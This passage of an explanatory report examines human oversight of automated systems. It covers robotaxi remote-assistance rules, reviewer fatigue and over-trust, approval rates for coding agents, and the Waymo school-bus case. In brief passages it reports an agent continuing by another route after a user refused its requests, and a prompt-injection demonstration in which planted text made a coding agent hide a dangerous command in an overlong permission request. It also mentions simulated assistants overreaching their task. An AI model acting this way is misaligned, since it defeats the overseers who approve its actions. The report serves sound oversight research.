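Opponents called the 10-minute limit infeasible, noting that some stretches of Californian highway run more than 60 miles between exits and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. This is a strong objection to a single limit for technicians, but not for remote workers, who don't have to travel. Applied to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 in February 2026, the staffing ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70, regardless of how often the cars asked for help. If the aim is a short wait, it makes more sense to regulate waiting time directly than to set a staffing ratio.

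The governor signed a milder version on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must dispatch technicians immediately, and the Department of Motor Vehicles must adopt guidelines on reasonable arrival times. Companies must also have enough communications capacity for their peak number of simultaneous remote sessions. That should prevent a surge from overloading the connection, but a connected car may still have to wait for a free reviewer. The summary includes no time limit for answering a car's own request.

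Fines can reach $10,000 for each autonomous vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Thirty minutes is a long delay for an ambulance on its way to a patient. Companies will also have to send the state quarterly data on response times, which could eventually support a stricter limit.

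The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in February 2026 that no standard limited the delay in transmitting driving data to a reviewer. Only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. On 31 March, his office announced that he was preparing a bill with standards for network delay and had asked the federal road safety agency to investigate the industry's practices (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

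Congress could also undo some of the state rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, contained a clause that would override all state and local laws on driverless vehicles. In April, the Californian committee considered it uncertain whether the act would pass, or pass in that form.

A limit on network delay would be easy to check, but that delay is probably the smallest part of the wait. A limit on the total time would also cover the queue and the reviewer's work. It need not apply to every request, since Waymo's cars resolve most of theirs before anyone answers. It would matter most for blocking referrals, especially when the car is stopped in traffic. Regulators would have to set the limit carefully, because a reviewer who has ten seconds to answer and faces a fine for being late may approve a manoeuvre before understanding the scene.

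## Reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamping

At ten referrals an hour, a purchasing manager rules on 80 cases in an eight-hour day. The calculations so far have assumed that the 80th ruling is as good as the first, but by then the manager may have started rubber-stamping, or approving cases without examining them. The review would still add expense and delay, but the company would get very little benefit from it. Psychologists have found at least four possible causes of rubber-stamping, including tiredness, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

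### Why reviewers miss things

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines seemed to miss more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in an experiment published in 1948. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step per second. Twelve times every half hour, or about once in 150 steps, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to press a key. People missed roughly 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour, with most of the decline coming early.

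This kind of lapse comes from watching for a long time while almost nothing happens. It applies more to a safety driver in a self-driving car than to Waymo's reviewers, who answer requests instead of watching particular cars.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, and they need more convincing that a doubtful shape is a target.

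Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the cases in a session where half showed cancer. So as agents improve and make fewer bad requests, their reviewers will probably miss a larger share of the bad ones. The total number of misses can still fall, as it would from 35 to 3 in 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures.

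An alert, careful reviewer may still trust the agent's recommendation too much. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial of this, which Anthropic helped to run. Fifty specialists in causal inference each spent about an hour analysing data with a coding agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a programme. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent argued for that option honestly, and the participants did not know about the coin flips.

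In the four choices, participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant that its preference made no difference. Afterwards, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, of 17 percentage points. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but an effect as large as the one on the four choices is unlikely to depend on that.

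Both options in this trial were defensible, so agreeing with the recommendation was not a mistake. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the recommendation is wrong. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A purchasing agent that sends the manager a proposed ruling with the case may have the same effect.

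People stop responding to an alert that keeps coming up and seldom matters. This is called habituation, and the best measurements of it come from hospital software that warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined overrides in outpatient clinics and judged about half of them appropriate.

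Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to study why clinicians stop accepting alerts. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance fell further as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient. The study found no effect of general workload, and clinicians did not gradually respond less to a newly introduced alert. This was not an experiment, but it suggests that uninformative repetition reduced acceptance more than tiredness did. When doctors stop reading alerts, they dismiss them and the action goes ahead, as it does when users of a software agent stop reading its prompts and approve them.

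### Content moderators

Social media companies employ far more human reviewers than robotaxi companies do, but the public evidence about their attention is weaker. In a 2020 report, Paul Barrett of New York University wrote that about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram and that they reviewed about three million posts a day. If each moderator worked five days a week, that is 280 posts per working day, or less than two minutes per post. In 2019, The Verge described a site in Phoenix where moderators reviewed up to 400 posts a day. In 2017, moderators told The Guardian that they often had only about ten seconds to decide.

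Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that the company made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. Barrett worked out that this would mean about 300,000 mistakes a day. These figures do not show how many of the mistakes moderators would have avoided by working more slowly. Some posts are hard to classify at any speed, and ordinary reviewers have little freedom to depart from a rule that fits badly. No public experiment seems to have varied moderators' workload and measured their errors.

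Facebook had much of the data it would need for such a test. At the Phoenix site, a second person rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, and the company wanted the two to agree 95% of the time. Comparing the scores from the first and last hours of a shift would show whether accuracy falls as people tire. This comparison would miss errors that both people make, for instance because they follow the same bad rule.

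Moderators also have to look at violence and abuse, which can wear people out even when the pace is slow. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Purchasing managers do not have to look at such material, so a daily case limit that suits one job may not suit the other.

### How often users approve

Makers of coding agents have published more direct figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. The share of prompts refused had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and the two figures may cover different groups of users.

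The same users reject far more often when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, turning down 39% of these plans. More rejections are to be expected, because a plan leaves more room for differences of taste than a single command does. But the figure shows that users are willing to refuse when they have something worth reading.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of how approval changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people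 who were unhappy with the agent probably quit long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The figures also don't show whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments.

Approval rates also leave out everyone who has stopped reviewing. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions in mid-2026 began with permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users had written standing permissions for commands, and nearly all of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

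*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver the work. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the refusals. Someone in that position has less reason to read the next prompt. Gomes and McPeak, writing about the coding tool Cursor, also report that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, though they were introducing a feature meant to reduce the number of prompts.

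### Telling careful approval from rubber-stamping

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are rubber-stamping. Suppose the purchasing managers receive 1,000 referrals and 2% of the agents' proposals are bad. Managers who rejected only those 20 proposals would approve 98% of the referrals.

| Manager | Approval rate | Bad proposals caught |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad proposal | 98% | 20 |
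| Catches half of them | 99% | 10 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects 20 proposals at random | 98% | 0.4 on average |

The perfect manager and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate. Chance also makes approval rates harder to compare. If each proposal has a 2% probability of being bad, the number of bad ones in a batch of 1,000 typically differs from 20 by about four, so a perfect manager could easily approve 98.4% of one batch and 97.6% of the next.

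In general, let b be the share of proposals that are bad, d the share of these that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

approval rate = 1 − b × d − (1 − b) × f

An approval rate of 97% could mean that 3% of the proposals are bad and the reviewer catches them all. It could also mean that 10% are bad and the reviewer catches three in ten, or that none are bad and the reviewer wrongly rejects 3%. The approval rate alone can't show how many proposals are bad, what share of those the reviewer catches (d), or how often the reviewer rejects good ones. Someone has to measure d separately, and there are three practical ways to get evidence about it.

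The most direct way to measure rubber-stamping is to plant cases with a known answer. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with an AI agent. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time.

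This is much better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 97% approval rate, but it may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. Still, users would have to be several times as careful with their own code to catch half of such commands.

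Decision times are easier to collect. A manager who reads four words a second needs ten seconds to read a 40-word prompt, so an approval after one second means the manager did not read it all. A long decision time is harder to interpret, because the manager may have been thinking or doing something else.

Spending longer on each decision may not help reviewers much. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or block every action and took about 8 seconds over each. Another group decided on only ten, because a program had already let the rest through, and took about 12 seconds over each. The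 second group blocked 54% of the seven excessive actions, compared with 60% in the first group.

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. In both groups, more than 80% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but few people would mind. A planted case should therefore be one that any careful reviewer would reject, because otherwise it measures the reviewer's preferences as well as their attention.

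A company can also wait to see how the approved cases turn out. Anthropic used an AI model to re-examine sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. The share in ordinary sessions must be much lower, because the flagged sessions were already suspicious. Outcomes are a useful check on the results from planted cases, since outcomes come from real work with real stakes. But problems with a bad supply contract may take a year to show, and if the manager refuses a good proposal, nobody finds out how it would have turned out.

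### A model of an overloaded reviewer

If more referrals make each review worse, an agent that asks more often could end up less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. A program gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100, and sends every action at or above some threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

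r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, until they catch only one in five. With a capacity of 25, they reach that level at the 65th review. The purchasing manager, at ten cases an hour, would reach it in the middle of the afternoon.

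Turan ran the model on 125 actions, of which 83 counted as dangerous because they needed approval or should never run. Lowering the threshold refers more actions to the reviewer, so the program misses fewer dangerous ones but the tired reviewer misses more.

| Capacity | Safest referral rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
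| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, referring 64% of the actions means 80 reviews. Weighted by reliability, these are worth about 52 reviews by someone fully alert. Referring all 125 actions raises the total only to about 61, because the 45 additional reviews are done at 20% reliability. The additional actions are also the ones the program rated least risky. They are mixed with the others in the queue, so the reviewer spends part of the alert period on safe actions and reviews more of the dangerous ones when tired.

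The result follows almost directly from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. No human reviewers took part. The risk labels are Turan's own judgments and could be disputed. When three AI personas (a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer) labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Turan acknowledges these limits and calls for a study with real reviewers.

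The model also leaves out rest, so its reviewers never recover. Two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and the model does not account for the fact that people are more likely to miss bad cases when they are rare.

Anthropic's test with planted commands gives some support for the downward slope in Turan's model. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The prompts may not have caused the whole decline, because the testers who reached the 50th may have been quick to approve commands from the start. The results fit the model's starting point badly, since a fresh reviewer in the model catches everything, while Anthropic's fresh testers missed about 83%. Most of their failures therefore happened before fatigue could have had much effect, and over-trust or habits from earlier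 work may explain them better.

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, fewer than the 25 that Turan's reviewers can make without a mistake. That could explain why cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten brought no improvement, but it doesn't explain why the participants let so many of the excessive actions through. Turan's reviewers make no mistakes for a while and then decline, whereas Mackworth's observers got worse early and then levelled off.

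Some reviewers do not seem to decline at all. In English breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with more than a million women at 46 screening centres, in which the second reader sometimes went through a batch in the opposite order from the first. If readers got worse as they went, this should have found more cancers, because the two would no longer both be tired for the same women. Detection did not improve, and it did not fall as readers worked through a batch. These readers were trained specialists who knew that a missed cancer could be fatal, and their batches were of limited length. How much reviewers decline evidently varies a lot between jobs, so a company should measure its own reviewers before it relies on anyone's capacity figure. Someone may also increase the load on purpose to exhaust the reviewers.

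### Rotation, load caps and planted cases

In Mackworth's clock experiments, observers' performance hardly declined when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. European aviation rules apply the same idea to airport security staff, who normally examine X-ray images of bags for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes on other work or rest.

The purchasing company could have each manager alternate between half an hour of answering referrals and half an hour of negotiating with suppliers. It would need twice as many people on the rota, but they would do useful work the rest of the time. Rotation probably helps most with monotonous work. The English screening trial suggests that it may achieve little for motivated specialists with interesting cases. Rotation also does nothing about over-trust, which affects reviewers from their first case.

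In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. They also argue that people who rely on AI agents for long periods lose the skills they need to supervise them. A 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres gives some support for this. After the centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. If the effect is real, though, a short break would not reverse it. Managers might need to do some purchasing themselves every week, without an agent, to stay good at judging it.

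The obvious response to Turan's model is to cap the number of cases each person reviews. But at 25 cases each, the company would need 32 managers instead of ten to handle its 800 daily referrals. The extra managers would be worth paying for only if they did well when fresh, and they may not, because even the freshest of Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in six. Nobody appears to have properly tested a cap for agent approvals.

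Sending people fewer unimportant alerts has better support, though the evidence is not conclusive. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-interaction warnings. One interrupted doctors with every warning, while the other showed the least serious ones without interrupting. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately serious warnings at the second hospital and 10% at the first. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and 29% is still low.

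Users do not necessarily choose well when they decide which prompts to receive. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but let 60% of the excessive actions go ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Yan had recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Still, nine in ten of the excessive actions that went ahead in this group did so because a participant approved a prompt.

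The order in which reviewers see cases also matters. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested software that sorts the suspicious emails employees report and explains its verdict on each. Security analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute of work, and both the sorting and the explanations contributed. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the software. Sorting puts the most likely attacks together at the top of the list, so analysts see them when they are freshest and attacks are no longer rare among the emails they are checking. But an attack that the software misclassifies goes to the bottom, where analysts expect to find nothing.

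To reduce over-trust, reviewers could commit to an answer before they see the agent's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar designs made people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions than simply showing them the suggestion with an explanation, though participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. However, in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, participants who had already taken a side often changed it, and an agent that favoured the other side raised the share who did so by 53 percentage points. Committing first also takes longer, because reviewers have to work out an answer even when the agent's is fine.

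Planted cases can improve attention as well as measure it. Mackworth's observers stayed alert when he told them after each signal whether they had caught it. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer targets when targets became rare again. Airport X-ray machines use a version of this, inserting images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and immediately showing screeners whether they caught them. People who expect targets more often also raise more false alarms, so the company would have to check whether its managers begin to reject more good proposals.

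Twenty planted proposals among 1,000 real ones would add 2% to the managers' workload and double the number of bad proposals they see. If managers had to catch at least 16 of the 20 to pass, one who catches 90% of bad proposals on average would pass about 96% of the time, and one who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. A test with five planted proposals would be far less reliable, because a manager who catches half on average would catch at least four of them nearly one time in five.

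The planted proposals have to look like real ones, and the software must not carry out the rulings on them. The company should not reveal which proposals are planted, but it should tell the managers that some are, or they will feel tricked when they find one. If a few managers do badly, the company can give them training or shorter shifts. If nearly all of them do, asking them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help, and the company should change what it sends them.

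## What the reviewer does not see

A company can rotate its managers, limit their caseloads and plant test cases, but the managers can still rule only on what reaches them. Suppose the agent refers the barter offer by asking only, "May I exchange 40 shelving units for a year's supply of boxes?" An alert, careful manager may well approve it without knowing that the supplier missed two deliveries last year or that the warehouse will need the shelving again in March, both of which the agent could have looked up and included.

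### How a case loses information

The agent may have hundreds of pages of emails, contracts and stock records. A manager who reads four words a second can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, so the agent has to leave out nearly everything. It can learn from earlier cases which facts matter in a routine case, but it has much less guidance in an unanticipated one, where knowing which facts would settle the matter would mean already having most of the answer.

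The agent summarizes the information it does send. For example, it describes a supplier that missed two of 40 deliveries as "generally reliable", which is fair enough for most purposes. But if both missed deliveries were of boxes in December, the company's busiest month, the summary leaves out what matters for this deal.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Save $9,000 on packaging" and "give away 40 shelving units" can describe the same exchange, but a busy manager may react differently to them. The agent can also lose information by asking a closed question. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", a manager who is unsure can't say so.

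The facts keep changing while the case waits in the queue. Another agent may sell 15 of the shelving units, and the manager will then approve a deal the company can no longer carry out.

More handoffs make all of this worse. In a 2007 experiment, British researchers passed information about 12 fictional patients through five successive handovers. Only 2.5% of the information survived with speech alone, compared with about 86% with note-taking and 99% with a printed sheet. Speech therefore kept roughly 48% per handover, and notes 97%. Software can forward text without losing any of it, so a chain of agents and managers could do as well as the printed sheet, but it will do worse if someone writes a new summary at each step. If each of four summaries keeps 90% of the relevant facts, only about 66% reach the last person.

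### A school bus in Austin

In one robotaxi case, federal investigators have published both the question the car's software sent and the answer it received. Their preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate companies.

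At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms (folding arms that carry stop signs) were extended on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming toward the school bus, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car. Once stopped, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before a reviewer in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

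The traffic rule was clear, and a better one would not have helped. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and the car had stopped. The uncertainty in its software was about a fact, and the rule determined what to do once somebody supplied that fact. The case is good evidence of how a referral can go wrong, but it shows very little about gaps in norms.

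#### Possible explanations

The NTSB has not determined the cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Until then, all the causes below are only candidates.

The reviewer may have had a poor view. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), reviewers can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and rewind. The 3D picture helps the reviewer understand the car's question, but it may leave out a flashing light that the software failed to recognise. Video can also catch a strobing light between flashes, when it is off. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has been running tests with the school district to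 learn more about the lighting patterns on stop arms, but this does not establish that the lights were the problem.

The reviewer may also have arrived too late to understand the scene. Waymo's reviewers do not follow particular cars, so this one probably joined after the car had stopped and would have had to rewind the video to see the bus pull up. The live video showed other cars driving past, which could suggest that the bus was not picking anyone up.

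The question may have been confusing. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the answer would be "no" if either was false. "Signals" could also mean turn signals. The question also left out what the car would do next. A reviewer who read "May I drive past this school bus?" might have looked more carefully.

Time pressure is another possible explanation. In its letter, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that it measures its reviewers on "correctness and handling time". Checking earlier video improves correctness but increases handling time. A reviewer can also simply press the wrong button.

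The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also raised the possibility that a slow connection gave the reviewer outdated information, or that the reviewer had no US driving licence. Neither seems very likely. The bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so an old picture could explain the answer only if it dated from before the bus extended them, and a normal network delay is far too short for that. Waymo requires its reviewers to be licensed, and the ones who lack American licences work in the Philippines. The question was also about what the bus was doing, which a person can see without knowing Texas law.

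The senator's office asked why the car followed unsafe advice when all seven companies had given assurances that their vehicles would not. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But a car that relies on a person to tell it whether a bus's signals are on is poorly placed to detect when the answer is wrong.

Whatever the cause, the wrong "no" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "yes" would have kept the car waiting until the bus left. Waymo could require a second reviewer to confirm any "no" to this question. If each reviewer wrongly answered "no" 1% of the time, independently, both would do so once in 10,000 such cases. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since two people looking at the same bad picture tend to make the same mistake. A separate source of information might help more. Koopman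 mentions that some school buses appear in online tracking apps, which Waymo could use to avoid those buses altogether.

#### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had worked. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software fault that the company introduced in August 2025. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and make it drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. It finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025.

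Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date, as the Austin case did, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story. Neither this story nor the longer account in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says that the query covers remote assistance. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) connects remote assistance to the query by opening with the Austin case, though it wrongly places the Waymo car behind the bus.

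The query could still cover remote assistance, because NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later incidents. The agency had already asked Waymo about it during the earlier investigation that this query replaced. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested the criteria that the software and the reviewers use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also requested all video of remote assistance in such incidents and an explanation of how Waymo designs changes to the reviewers' interface.

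Reviewers are not to blame for the whole series. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta six more, but the NTSB has so far described a wrong answer from a reviewer in only one incident. Waymo's recall report attributes the earlier cases to software. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it has received no citations since March 2026, which could mean that it has fixed the main problem, whatever that was.

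### Posts without their context

Content moderators have a similar problem with text. The comment "good riddance" may be about the demolition of a car park or somebody's death, depending on the post above it. A moderator who sees only the comment has to guess. Even with the whole thread on the screen, a moderator may not know the language or local history needed to understand it.

In December 2020, a Facebook user posted a version of a popular meme in which a sweating cartoon character can't decide which of two buttons to press. The character had a Turkish flag for a face. One button was labeled with the claim that the Armenian genocide was a lie, and the other with the claim that the Armenians were terrorists who had deserved it. Facebook removed the meme. Someone who doesn't know the Turkish government's position on the genocide could easily take it for an attack on the victims. A majority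 of the Oversight Board read it as satire about a government that holds two contradictory positions, and in May 2021 the Board had Facebook restore it.

The Board recommended that Facebook give moderators access to its local teams when a post might be satire, and enough time to consult them. The time is harder to provide, because a colleague in another office can easily take longer to answer a message than a moderator has to review the whole post.

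Reviewers sometimes make the wrong decision even when the context is available. In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional form of shell beadwork, to draw attention to the unmarked graves found at a former residential school in Canada. The work was titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", after a notorious slogan for the forced assimilation of Indigenous children. The accompanying text explained all this. Meta's software flagged the post as hate speech, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator rejected the artist's appeal. Meta admitted the mistake only after the Oversight Board took up the case.

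Both moderators had the explanation in front of them, so the failure came at least partly from inattention or from how they understood the rules. But the second moderator might not have known that the user disputed the first decision, so the Board asked Meta to test whether moderators become more accurate when told they are reviewing an appeal, and whether letting users add context helps. It also wanted Meta to measure the effect on speed.

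Meta later let people who appeal choose a reason from a menu. According to the Board, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024, and eight in ten of these users gave a reason. About a third of them chose "it was a joke". If moderators instead spent ten seconds reading a written explanation for each of those 5.6 million appeals, they would need more than 15,000 hours. A menu choice takes about a second to read, or about 1,600 hours in total, but it contains far less information, and a user who did mean to insult someone can also choose "it was a joke".

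### Traces and summaries from software agents

A software agent can keep a much better record than a car or a social media user. An action trace lists each step of a run, such as opening a file or running a command, along with the results. A reviewer with the trace can in principle check anything the agent claims, but the reviewer may not have it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found that for many business products, public documents did not make clear whether customers could inspect traces of individual runs.

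A trace can also be too long for the manager to read in full. If the purchasing agent prepares the barter offer in 300 steps and each takes five seconds to read, the manager would need 25 minutes to review them all. So the agent writes a summary, and the manager depends on the agent to report its own work fairly.

A 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues gives some idea of how far a one-sided account can mislead people. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. In one version, an expert who had read the story argued for one answer, using selected quotations. The expert was assigned the wrong answer half the time. The judges chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other version, two experts argued for opposite answers, and the judges chose correctly 84% of the time. The experts were people rather than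 AI agents, and an honest agent would not argue for an answer it knew was wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that a manager would make a better decision after seeing the case against the barter deal as well as the case for it.

Summaries can also mislead without anyone intending it. In a 2025 study, Abeer Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product about 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few participants, and choosing a headset differs from approving an agent's action. But the purchasing manager's task is similar, and a summary that leaves out a supplier's faults would probably have a similar effect. Over-trust makes the problem worse, because a manager who trusts the agent is less likely to open the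 trace.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that text planted where a coding agent would read it could lead the agent to write a very long permission request. The harmless part filled the user's screen and the dangerous command scrolled out of sight, so the user approved a command they had not seen.

One remedy is to have the surrounding program, rather than the agent, write the most important part of the request. The program has the exact command it is about to run, so it can always display that command in full and in the same place. In the purchasing example, it can also copy the price and the supplier's delivery record into the request straight from the company's database. The agent can still add its own explanation underneath. This remedy protects only the facts somebody thought to include in the template, so it works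 better for familiar risks than for something like barter.

### What hospitals gained from structured handoffs

The best evidence on whether better handoffs prevent mistakes comes from hospitals. When one doctor's shift ends, the next has to take over patients they may never have met. I-PASS is a handoff method named for its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

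Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) compared 10,740 admissions from before and after nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada introduced I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the other rates fell because patients in the second period were healthier.

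The spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4, but the doctors passed on more of what mattered. This suggests that the order and choice of information had been a bigger problem than the lack of time.

Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and the study had no separate control group, so other improvements at the hospitals may have contributed to the fall. The programme also included workshops, observation and feedback, and the researchers could not tell how much the format achieved alone. Doctors who hand over patients share years of training, whereas a purchasing manager and an AI agent have much less in common. That could make a fixed format more useful, or it could mean that the format omits more of what the recipient needs to know.

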